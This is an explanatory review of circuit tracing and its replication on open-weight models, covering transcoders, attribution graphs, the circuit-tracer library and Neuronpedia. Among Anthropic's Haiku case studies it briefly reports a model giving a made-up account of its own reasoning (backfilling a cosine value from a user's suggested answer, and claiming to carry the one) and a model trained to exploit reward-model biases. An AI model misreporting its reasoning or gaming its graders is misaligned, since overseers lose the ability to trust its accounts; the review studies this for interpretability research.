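# Open replications of circuit tracing on open-weight language models

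## What circuit tracing does and what Anthropic reported in March 2025

Circuit tracing is a method for finding the internal steps a language model takes to produce a particular output. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published it on 27 March 2025 in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), describes the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

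Only Anthropic has the trained parameters of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so researchers elsewhere have tried circuit tracing on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect. They have mainly used Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Their work provides evidence on whether the mechanisms Anthropic described also occur in other models, and whether the method works for other researchers.

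### Neurons, features and transcoders

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments or punctuation marks) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Each token position has a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which the model's layers update one after another. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes each position separately through many simple units called neurons and adds its result to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

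Listing the active neurons and what each one responds to mostly fails to explain a prediction, because neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that each responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept across many of them. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), who introduced the main open-source software for circuit tracing in *circuit-tracer*, add that neurons are non-zero so often that it is hard to tell when one is really responding to something.

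Circuit tracing avoids the problem by using a second network, called a transcoder, whose units are easier to read. A transcoder takes the same input as an MLP and learns to predict that MLP's output through a very wide hidden layer in which almost every unit is zero on any given token. These units are called features, and ideally each one responds to a single recognisable concept. To label a feature, a researcher reads the passages on which it is most active and checks which output tokens it makes more likely.

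The simpler design is the per-layer transcoder (PLT), which imitates the MLP of one layer. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, write it as

$$\mathbf{z} = f(\mathbf{W}_{enc}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{h}}' = \mathbf{W}_{dec}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

where **h** is the MLP's input, **z** is the list of feature activations and **h̃′** is the imitation of the MLP's output. The function *f* turns negative values, and in some versions small ones, into zeros. Each feature thus has an encoder vector, the pattern it detects, and a decoder vector, the thing it writes when active. Training reduces the gap between the imitation and the real output while keeping the number of active features low, and the language model itself stays fixed throughout. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used for Alibaba's Qwen-3 models have 163,840 features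 in every layer.

Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Its features read the residual stream at one layer but contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\mathbf{x}^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

Here **x**^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, **a**^ℓ holds the feature activations at that layer, and **ŷ**^ℓ is the reconstructed MLP output. JumpReLU returns zero for inputs below a threshold and leaves inputs above it unchanged. The sum makes the transcoder cross-layer because the reconstruction at layer 10, for example, adds contributions from features at layers 1 to 10.

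A CLT gives shorter explanations than a set of PLTs. Models often amplify the same information over many layers, and PLTs have a separate feature for each repetition. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a per-layer path of length seven that consisted entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT collapsed them all into features at layer 1. This could misrepresent the original model, which may really use seven steps. A CLT also has more decoder parameters than a set of PLTs, by a factor of roughly half the number of layers in the model, or about 13 for a 26-layer model.

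### From a prompt to an attribution graph

Circuit tracing aims to produce an attribution graph, which is a diagram of how much each token and feature contributes to later features and to the model's answer for a single prompt. One such prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin".

The first step is to replace every MLP's output with the transcoder's output, which produces the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues developed the method on an 18-layer research model. With their largest CLT for that model, which had 10 million features, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They made the test hard by including only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement model that differs from the original on half the prompts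 can't be relied on by itself to explain a specific answer.

They therefore add an error term at each layer and token position, equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction. The corrected version, called the local replacement model, matches the original's activations and output exactly, but only for that prompt. The error terms appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs. Nobody can interpret them, so they show which parts of the computation the graph doesn't explain.

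Attention and normalisation are still nonlinear, so a contribution's effect depends on everything else present. Attention combines a pattern, which sets how much each position draws on each earlier one, with a transformation of the content it carries across. Normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. The method freezes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values from the original model's run. Only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers then lie between one feature's output and another's input, so direct effects are linear and a researcher can split a feature's input exactly among its sources.

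Because attention patterns are frozen, the graph doesn't show why the model attended to particular tokens. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph for this prompt connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but omits the interesting part, presumably the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which this gap made their graphs essentially useless.

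With the nonlinearities frozen, the edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is the source's activation multiplied by a virtual weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

The weight is called "virtual" because it is not one of the model's parameters. The matrix *J* carries the vector that the source feature writes at layer ℓ through the residual stream and the frozen attention to the target's layer ℓ_t and position c_t, and the weight measures how well the result lines up with the pattern that the target detects. The sum runs over all the layers to which the source writes before the target reads; with a PLT it has a single term. One backward pass through the frozen model, the same operation that computes gradients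 in training, gives all the edges into one target. In Anthropic's CLT, these edges add up to the target's input before its threshold applies.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next job is pruning. Direct edges are a poor guide to importance, because a node may act mainly through intermediaries. The pruning algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge, rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and collects the results in a matrix *Â*. Total influence is then

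$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

in which *Â* covers one-step paths, *Â*² covers two-step paths, and so on. By default the algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges about five-hundredfold. For one acronym prompt the default left 55 nodes, while a threshold of 95% left 236.

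An analyst still has to interpret those nodes, and usually merges features that play the same role on the prompt into supernodes. In another acronym example, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the answer, "DAG", so the three became one supernode. These groupings are a matter of judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering but found no method that could produce all the groupings they wanted.

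The graph describes the replacement model and is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers suppress a feature in the original model as it runs, or inject one from another prompt, and compare the result with the graph's prediction. Anthropic's usual technique, constrained patching, holds the MLP outputs at their altered values over a chosen range of layers, so knock-on effects can arise only after that range. Researchers choose the size of the change. Setting a feature to zero often had too little effect, and Anthropic's researchers commonly had to set it to a negative multiple of its normal value.

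With attention frozen, suppressing feature A will almost inevitably reduce feature B if the graph has a direct edge between them, because the edge and the experiment use the same weights. Longer chains provide a more informative test. If A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A should also weaken C and the output beyond it. Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the effects on other features with the influence the graphs assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, though agreement between the replacement and original models worsened many layers downstream.

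### The replacement score, with a small example

The error nodes make it possible to measure how much of a graph is readable. The replacement score is the fraction of path influence from the input tokens to the output that passes only through non-error nodes, as defined in *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance study that trains a new CLT for Qwen3-8B.

Suppose a graph has one token, two features and one error node. Feature F1 has an activation of 2.0, and the virtual weight from F1 to F2 is 0.6, so the edge between them is 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2. The error node adds 0.3 to F2, whose total input is 1.5. After rescaling, F1 supplies 1.2/1.5 = 0.8 of F2's input and the error node supplies 0.2. The token supplies all of F1's input, and F2 supplies all of the output's input. The path from the token through F1 and F2 to the output therefore has strength 1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.8,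 which is the replacement score.

The effect of errors compounds along a path. If a second error node supplied a fifth of F1's input, the score would drop to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, even though at least 80% of the input to each node still came from readable sources. A companion measure, the completeness score, averages the non-error share of each node's input, weighted by the node's influence on the output, and is usually much higher. For one sample prompt on the 18-layer model, the CLT graph scored 0.61 on replacement and 0.80 on completeness, while the PLT graph scored 0.37 and 0.78. On Qwen3-8B, Zhuo and colleagues' best CLT averaged 0.617 and 0.902 over 100 prompts. The models and prompts differ, so the near-identical replacement scores do not show that the two CLTs are equally good.

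A high score also doesn't make a graph understandable. Using all the model's own neurons as features would give a score of exactly 1.0, because error nodes would have nothing left to absorb, but the graph would be as hard to read as the neurons are. Comparisons therefore make sense only between methods that use similar numbers of active units. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed neurons with the weaker activations removed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) suggests that this advantage depends on the transcoder. On 30 prompts, with 10 to 100 active units, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than a sparse selection of neurons, but TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of the most active features, did not.

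### What Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic trained a 30-million-feature CLT for Haiku. An average of 235 features were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. Lindsey and colleagues used it for a series of case studies that later became targets for replication on open models.

The Dallas prompt is their introductory example. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut as well as the two-step inference.

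In a second study, on concepts that do not depend on language, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Replacing the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt produced a suitable synonym in each language, although this took six times the features' normal activation. English was still something of a default, because the shared features had stronger direct connections to English output words.

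Haiku used parallel pathways for arithmetic. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimated the sum while another found its last digit. The second pathway used features that work like entries in an addition table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 giving a number ending in 5. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had reached 95, it described carrying the one, as taught in school, but the graph contained no such procedure.

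Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off toxic gas when mixed. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for particular kinds of harm fed more general "harmful request" features, which led to refusal features. They suspect that the model learns about separate harms from its initial training text, and that fine-tuning, which later shapes its behaviour in conversation, connects them.

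The hallucination study found that "can't answer" features were active in any conversation unless other features suppressed them, as those for familiar names such as Michael Jordan did. Haiku normally declined to name a sport for the unknown Michael Batkin, but it named one when researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features. The same circuit could explain a real error, in which Haiku credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write. On this explanation, his name was familiar enough to weaken the "can't answer" features even though the model lacked the answer.

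Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which the reasoning Haiku wrote out before answering did not match its computation. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. Haiku cannot work out that cosine directly, and the user had suggested a final answer of 4. The graph showed Haiku working backward from 4 to 0.8, the cosine value that would produce it, and then presenting 0.8 as though it had calculated it. For an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the real calculation.

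The study of hidden goals used a different model, which researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the networks that grade answers during training. Lindsey and colleagues used a separate 10-million-feature CLT and found a feature for those biases that was active in all 100 of their test conversations, whatever the subject. One bias favoured poems that end with an extra verse about the task itself. Suppressing the bias-related features cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to about 12%.

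Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, calls rhyming poetry the cleanest published test case for whether language models plan ahead. Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku, which writes one token at a time, to improvise by choosing a rhyme only at the end of the line. They gave it the opening "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline token before the second line, where features for the rhyming sound activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers then suppressed both candidates and injected a "green" feature from another poem, trying one token position at a time. This changed the final word's probability only when done at the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the injected word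 in 70% of cases.

The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it. The same "rabbit" features helped to produce "like" in the middle of the line, through features for comparisons, and suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model towards a phrase that suited "habit". Hanna and Ameisen later distinguished forward planning, in which an internal representation causes a specific later word, from backward planning, in which the representation also shapes the preceding words so that the later word fits. Lindsey and colleagues reported both, which is a stronger claim than that a rhyme can be detected in advance.

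The rhyme result calls for some caution. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the CLT lacked features for the other words or the model does not always plan, and their data cannot distinguish the two. The position experiment used a single poem, and Jacopin points out that the paper gives no numerical strength for the intervention. The 70% figure may also come from a loose count, since one published success for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

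Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published case studies as existence proofs drawn from those successes. Even with Anthropic's own tools, the method will probably not give satisfying insight on a new prompt picked at random.

### Why outsiders could not repeat the experiments exactly

An exact repetition would run the same prompts through the same model, with the same CLT, and check whether the same features and effects appeared. Outsiders had neither the parameters of Claude 3.5 Haiku nor the 30-million-feature CLT. They could browse the finished graphs on Anthropic's website but could not recompute them or intervene on any feature. In September 2026, Jacopin noted that nobody outside Anthropic had yet checked the newline experiment from end to end.

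Anthropic published enough for others to build their own version. *Circuit Tracing* contains the equations, pseudocode for pruning and advice on training, and Anthropic released the code for the graph viewer under a permissive licence. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100, a high-end AI chip, which is feasible for a university group. A CLT with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. For those without enough computing power to train a CLT, they advised that PLTs, or even raw neurons, would still give useful results.

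Outside work has therefore taken two forms. Some groups rebuilt the method, writing their own software or training their own transcoders. Others ran generalisation tests to see whether a published result also appears on a different model or transcoder. A positive result shows that a mechanism is not unique to Haiku, but it cannot confirm what happens inside Haiku.

Negative results are harder to interpret. Jacopin's study, which he describes as a stress test and not a faithful reproduction, differs from Anthropic's in several ways at once. His models are two to three orders of magnitude smaller than he takes Haiku to be, and his CLTs have between ten and two thousand times fewer features. Without attribution graphs for those CLTs, he had to choose features by the words they promote. If an effect does not appear under these conditions, the small model may lack the ability, the transcoder may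 lack the feature, the researcher may have chosen the wrong feature, or Anthropic's claim may be less general than it seemed.

Some of the open replication work also has ties to Anthropic. Four people wrote *circuit-tracer*. Two of them, Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, led the original papers, and the other two did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Ameisen also co-wrote the Qwen-3 planning study. Results from the software on open models are public and anyone can rerun them, but results from groups with no connection to Anthropic are stronger evidence that the method works when other people use it.

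## The circuit-tracer library and the Neuronpedia graph explorer, from May 2025

Two months after publishing its papers, Anthropic released free software for circuit tracing on open-weight models, announcing it on 29 May 2025 in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). The Python library, circuit-tracer, computes attribution graphs, and a web version on Neuronpedia lets people make and read these graphs without writing code. Michael Hanna, of the University of Amsterdam, and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the library as Anthropic Fellows, mentored by Ameisen and Lindsey. Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, built the web version.

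Researchers already had several libraries for training transcoders and similar networks, but Hanna and colleagues knew of only one, feature-circuits, that could assemble the resulting features into a graph. Earlier open-source work of this kind had been limited to models with at most 2 billion parameters. Feature-circuits also required a dataset of examples and a measure of performance, whereas circuit-tracer needs only a prompt.

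Later studies that use these tools are not fully independent. Even when an outside researcher chooses the prompts, reads the graphs and designs the experiments, the attribution code and often the transcoders come from circuit-tracer's developers. A mistake in either could affect every study that relied on it, so agreement among these studies is weaker evidence for the method than agreement among fully independent ones would be. The 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B is a partial exception, because its first transcoders came from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope project in 2024.

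Groups that wrote their own software don't use the shared code, but they also had help. Neuronpedia's founder, Johnny Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, credits Anthropic with spending significant time helping other organisations implement the method properly. Neuronpedia also lists Anthropic among its supporters, along with Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and others.

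### One prompt through the software

The library's introductory example uses the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The user first loads a model and its transcoders by giving the name of each on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The library combines them into a single object called the replacement model, which it uses in every later step.

The next step, attribution, takes one command. By default, the graph covers the model's ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller number already accounts for 95% of the probability. A confident prediction may need only one or two. On a prompt about the capital of Texas, Gemma-2-2B gave its top five tokens a combined probability of 65%, and the fifth had 3.6%. Five more tokens, each with at most 3.6%, could not have raised the total to 95%, so the limit of ten applied. The library then works backwards from the chosen tokens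 and returns a table of the direct effects of every input token, feature and error node.

Users can also choose what the graph explains, such as a particular token or a direction in the model's internal space. If they select the difference between two tokens' logits, the graph shows what favoured one answer over the other. The current package, which Hanna and colleagues describe on the Python Package Index, includes a demonstration of these custom targets.

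The user then sets the pruning thresholds. In the Jordan example, Hanna and colleagues keep 95% of the edge influence, while the command-line version keeps the usual 98%. Anyone comparing two graphs therefore needs to know the thresholds used for each.

The pruned graph opens in a browser, in the viewer that Anthropic designed for its own papers. It has four panes:

- The main pane shows the whole graph, with the prompt's tokens along the bottom and the model's layers above them. The user can prune it further here.
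- A second pane lists the nodes that most affect the selected node and those it most affects.
- The feature pane shows the passages on which the selected feature was most active, the output tokens it makes most and least likely, and some summary statistics. The user can write a label for the feature here.
- The subgraph pane contains the user's simplified diagram. Users pin the nodes they consider important and group them into supernodes.

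The page's web address stores the whole diagram, so a researcher can share an interpretation by sending a link, and a script can extract the chosen features from it for an experiment.

In the last step, the user intervenes by specifying a layer, a token position, a feature and its new value. In the Jordan example, the user sets feature 3829 in layer 8 to 5.0 at position 3. The library returns the new output scores and the new activations of the other features. It can also maintain a change while the model generates a longer passage. By default it uses iterative patching, in which later layers respond to the change as it reaches them, but it also offers constrained patching, Anthropic's usual technique. The two methods can give different results, so it is important for a replication to report which one it used as well as the size of the intervention.

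### Feature labels on Neuronpedia

When someone makes a graph on Neuronpedia, most of its features already have a short description written by a language model. These descriptions make the explorer much quicker to use, but Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, acknowledges that automatic labelling often fails and gives examples from Gemma-2-2B.

Neuronpedia's older labelling method relied mostly on the tokens that activated a feature. It labelled one feature "citation numbers", although the next token in every example was "8". Lin's new method also shows the labelling model which tokens came next and which output tokens the feature promotes, and it produced the label "say 8". This matters in circuit tracing because the analyst is often looking for the features that push the model towards its answer. Neuronpedia applied the new method to the last ten layers of Gemma-2-2B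 (16 to 25). Lin warns that it may do worse on subtle patterns across longer texts, though he had not found a case. Anyone who draws a conclusion from a graph still has to read the example passages.

Hanna and colleagues describe both annotating features and grouping them into supernodes as highly manual. Giuseppe Birardi's method, which appears in Neuronpedia's November 2025 update *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, is one attempt to automate the grouping. The method tests features on a set of related prompts and groups them by concept. On graphs about US state capitals, its simplified diagrams had a replacement score of about 0.54 and a completeness score of about 0.83.

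### Memory, model size and prompt length

A model's transcoders are often much larger than the model. Those for Qwen-3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, have 163,840 features per layer. Each feature has two vectors of 2,560 numbers, so each layer's transcoder has about 840 million parameters. The total for the model's 36 layers is about 30 billion, more than seven times the number in the model. At 32-bit precision they would occupy about 120 gigabytes, more than most GPUs can hold.

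circuit-tracer therefore keeps the decoder vectors on disk and loads them only when it needs them. This keeps its memory use close to that of the original model. Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma-2-2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. Google Colab, a service that runs Python code on Google's computers, offers a 15 GB GPU free of charge, so a student with no special hardware can trace Gemma-2-2B.

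Hanna and colleagues tested the library on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The package now lists transcoders for models of up to 27 billion, but gives no test results or memory requirements for them. At the usual 16-bit precision, a 27-billion-parameter model takes up 54 GB before any transcoder is loaded, and as of November 2025 the library was built to run with the whole model on one GPU. Some open-weight models are far larger, with a trillion parameters.

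Long prompts are a separate problem because the number of active features grows in proportion to the prompt's length, and the table of effects between features grows with the square of that number. The command-line version limits a graph to 7,500 features by default, which still allows 56 million possible entries in the table. When Neuronpedia added Qwen-3-4B in August 2025, it accepted prompts of at most 64 tokens. This was awkward for a model designed to write out its reasoning before answering, since the reasoning alone can run to thousands of tokens.

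### Which models have open transcoders

Nobody can trace a model without transcoders for it, and few groups have trained them. Their availability has largely determined which of Anthropic's results other people could test, and on which models. The main releases were:

| Released | Models | Type | Trained by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Gemma-2-2B | PLT | Google DeepMind (Gemma Scope, 2024) |
| May 2025 | Llama-3.2-1B | PLT | circuit-tracer's developers |
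| August 2025 | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B | CLT | circuit-tracer's developers |
| August 2025 | Qwen-3 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B | PLT | circuit-tracer's developers |
| December 2025 | Qwen-3 0.6B and 1.7B | CLT | bluelightai |
| December 2025 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | PLT | Google DeepMind (Gemma Scope 2) |
| December 2025 | Gemma 3 270M and 1B | CLT | Google DeepMind (Gemma Scope 2) |

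The first release thus covered two small models and only with PLTs, although Anthropic's published results all came from CLTs. Open CLTs followed in August: two for Gemma-2-2B, with 426,000 and 2.5 million features, and one for Llama-3.2-1B, with 524,000. The largest has a twelfth as many features as the CLT that Anthropic trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues mistakenly list "Llama-3.1-1B" among the supported models at one point in their joint review of circuit research, which five organisations published on Neuronpedia in August 2025. They mean Llama-3.2-1B, the name they use elsewhere in the review.

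With the Qwen-3 transcoders, researchers could study the same behaviour in models of different sizes from one family. The set for the 4-billion-parameter model had about 1,460 downloads on the Hugging Face page for Hanna's *Qwen-3 Transcoders*, while each of the other four had between 357 and 586. The 4-billion-parameter model was also the only one of the five that Neuronpedia had added to its explorer at that stage. The CLTs for the two smallest models came from outside the circuit-tracer team, in bluelightai's *Qwen3 Cross-layer Transcoders* (2025).

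Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025. It covers every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, in both the pretrained versions, which only continue text, and the instruction-tuned versions, which answer users. Covering the instruction-tuned versions is useful for replication because several of the Haiku studies, such as those on refusal and on unfamiliar names, concern how a model responds in conversation. For the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, circuit-tracer's demonstration has to use transcoders trained on the pretrained model. Gemma Scope 2 is less useful for work with CLTs, which Hugging Face's *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists for only the two smallest models.

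The current package also lists a CLT for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

### Additions since the first release

Version 0.2.0 of circuit-tracer, released in August 2025, added support for CLTs and reduced memory use. In the same month, Neuronpedia added steering to the explorer, which let users suppress or strengthen a node or supernode in the browser. They could also steer with a feature that wasn't in the graph, such as by adding a California feature to the Dallas prompt. Steering worked only for Gemma-2-2B until November, when Neuronpedia added it for Qwen-3-4B.

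The November update also made it easier to judge a graph. The explorer now showed replacement and completeness scores for each graph and for the user's simplified diagram. For Gemma-2-2B, users could run the same prompt with both Google DeepMind's PLTs and the Fellows' CLT and compare the results. A step that appears with only one of them may come from the transcoder rather than the model.

*Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, January 2026) describes version 0.3.1, which extended the library to any language model in Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used collection of model code. The user must write a short mapping that specifies where the model's parts are, and still needs transcoders. This extension relies on NNsight, a library for reading and changing a model's internal activity, and it allowed Neuronpedia to offer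 tracing for Gemma 3. Circuit-tracer's developers still call the NNsight option experimental, and it is slower and uses more memory than the default. The Gemma 3 transcoders, including those for the 27-billion-parameter model, work only with this option.

In April 2026 Neuronpedia began to offer graphs that include attention, using a method from OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University. The graphs mark attention features with triangles and transcoder features with circles (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). When a user selects a triangle, the explorer lists the pairs of features that led the model to attend from one position to another. Anthropic's original graphs do not include these pairs. The method is available only for Qwen-3-1.7B. The same update added support for TopK transcoders, so that people could load a set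 that Zheng Zhao and colleagues at Meta had trained.

The newest packaged release of circuit-tracer is 0.5.0. A user called Caerii published it from a separate copy of the code, although the package lists Decode Research's repository as the project's home. Neuronpedia now has its own software for running models, which Lin (2026) announced in August in *Introducing: interp-engine*. This software handles circuit tracing and the site's other tools, and Lin reports checking its outputs on more than 50 models against other software. Researchers who want to reproduce a graph exactly should therefore record the software version and the date as well as the prompt.

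Visitors to Neuronpedia generated almost 5,000 graphs in the explorer's first 15 days, or more than 300 a day. The last published total, just over 7,000 in August 2025, implies that the rate fell to about 40 a day once the initial interest passed. These figures count every graph anyone made, including repeats and casual experiments, so they are a poor measure of how much research the explorer has supported. Since April 2026, the headlines on Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, have mostly been about newer methods, such as one that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text.

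## First results repeated on open models: two-step facts and language switching

Hanna and colleagues, who developed circuit-tracer, were the first to repeat Anthropic's results on an open model. In Gemma-2-2B, they reproduced two findings from the Haiku study: the two-step inference about Dallas and the separation of meaning from language. But each demonstration used a single prompt, and two of the four researchers had led the original work, so the larger tests that other groups ran later are stronger evidence.

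### Dallas, Texas and Sacramento

The figure reporting the Dallas result uses the prompt "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The paper's text words it as "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", so anyone repeating the experiment should try both. Gemma-2-2B gave "Austin" a probability of 0.441, followed by "not" at 0.077 and "the" at 0.053.

Hanna and colleagues computed the graph with the largest open CLT for this model, labelled it by hand, and found a group of Texas features. A second graph, for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, contained a group of California features. On the Dallas prompt, they then multiplied the Texas features by −4 at the position of "Dallas" and set the California features to 10 times their original value, presumably their value on the Oakland prompt. They used constrained patching over layers 16 to 21, a range late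 enough for every altered feature to have an effect. "Sacramento" became the top answer with a probability of 0.303, and "Austin" fell to third with 0.087.

The swap worked much as it had in Haiku. Like Haiku, Gemma-2-2B uses a shortcut as well as two-step inference. In their joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe paths in the model that run directly from Dallas to Austin, alongside the route through Texas.

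The researchers chose the intervention strengths by hand in both studies. Feature activations are never negative when the model runs normally, so Gemma-2-2B never reaches −4 times the usual value by itself. A successful swap shows that the later layers can use the California features to produce a Californian answer. It doesn't measure how much the model depended on the Texas features, since at such strengths even a minor pathway might change the output.

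The swap also doesn't prove that the California features represent only the state. "San", presumably the start of San Francisco or San Diego, ranked second with 0.112, so the features may promote Californian cities in general as well as supplying the state whose capital the model looks up. Hanna and colleagues don't report changing random features by the same amounts, which would have shown whether the choice of features mattered.

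The joint review compares attribution graphs to execution traces. A single graph can show how a model got from Dallas to Austin, but not directly how it stores facts in general. A separate test was needed to see whether the result extends to other states, and it came in 2026.

### A Spanish sentence continued in English

For the second study, Hanna and colleagues used the prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays") and Google DeepMind's PLTs. The graph had separate groups of features for basketball and for Spanish. They set the Spanish features to −2 times their original value at every position except the beginning-of-text marker, and kept them suppressed while the model wrote. Without the change, Gemma-2-2B continued with "baloncesto en la NBA". With it, the model switched to English but stayed on the topic of basketball, writing "basket for the Boston Celtics".

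The Gemma experiment supports the claim that a model represents the language of a sentence partly separately from its content. This is narrower than the claim supported by Anthropic's experiment on Haiku, which used features from an English prompt to change the answer in three languages. The Gemma experiment used one language and only switched features off. Its result also fits the finding that English is something of a default in Haiku, because Gemma-2-2B moved to English without anyone activating English features.

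However, the features may not be specific to Spanish. In the published graph, the group is labeled "Spanish / non-English text" and has 13 features in layers 17 to 25, the last third of the model. Suppressing features that respond to any non-English language would probably have the same result. Hanna and colleagues print one sampled continuation and give no success rate for other sentences.

### Clause boundaries in Llama-3.2-1B

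Agreement with an earlier method is another kind of evidence. The joint review cites features in Llama-3.2-1B that track where clauses end, a result Hanna and Aaron Mueller first obtained with a different method of building feature circuits. The features matter for fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" may be the thing the suspect changed (if the sentence continues "he was arrested") or the subject of a new clause (if it continues "was discarded").

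Transcoder graphs contained features that seemed to mark a token as the end of a clause or the subject of a sentence, and intervening on the clause-boundary features changed how the model continued the fragment. This supports the method more than any claim about Haiku, since the Haiku study had no such experiment. The result is useful because the researchers already had reason to expect these features, so they were less free to impose an interpretation on the graph. However, Hanna worked on both the earlier study and the library, and the review gives no success rate.

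### Swapping facts across 50 states

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports the most thorough test of the Dallas result. Neither author developed circuit-tracer, although Paulo, who works at the research group EleutherAI, co-wrote the joint review. They also used the developers' largest CLT for Gemma-2-2B, so only the labelling and the experiments are independent.

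Probe prompting, Birardi's method for grouping features automatically, uses fixed rules. A language model writes four or five short prompts that vary the concepts in the original, and the software records where each feature is most active on them. For example, one feature peaks at "is" on the Dallas prompt. On the other prompts it peaks at "is", "the" or "as", but always just before "capital". The rules therefore label it as a feature that promotes the word "capital" and group it with others of the same kind. From the Dallas prompt alone, it would look like a detector for "is".

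*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, an earlier account of the method, included no interventions. It reported that about 64% of features carried over when one city replaced another in a prompt. The share was 80% to 92% in early layers and at most about half in late ones, which would make sense if late features are closer to the specific answer. The method failed on a French version of "the opposite of small is" with English probes, but worked better with French probes.

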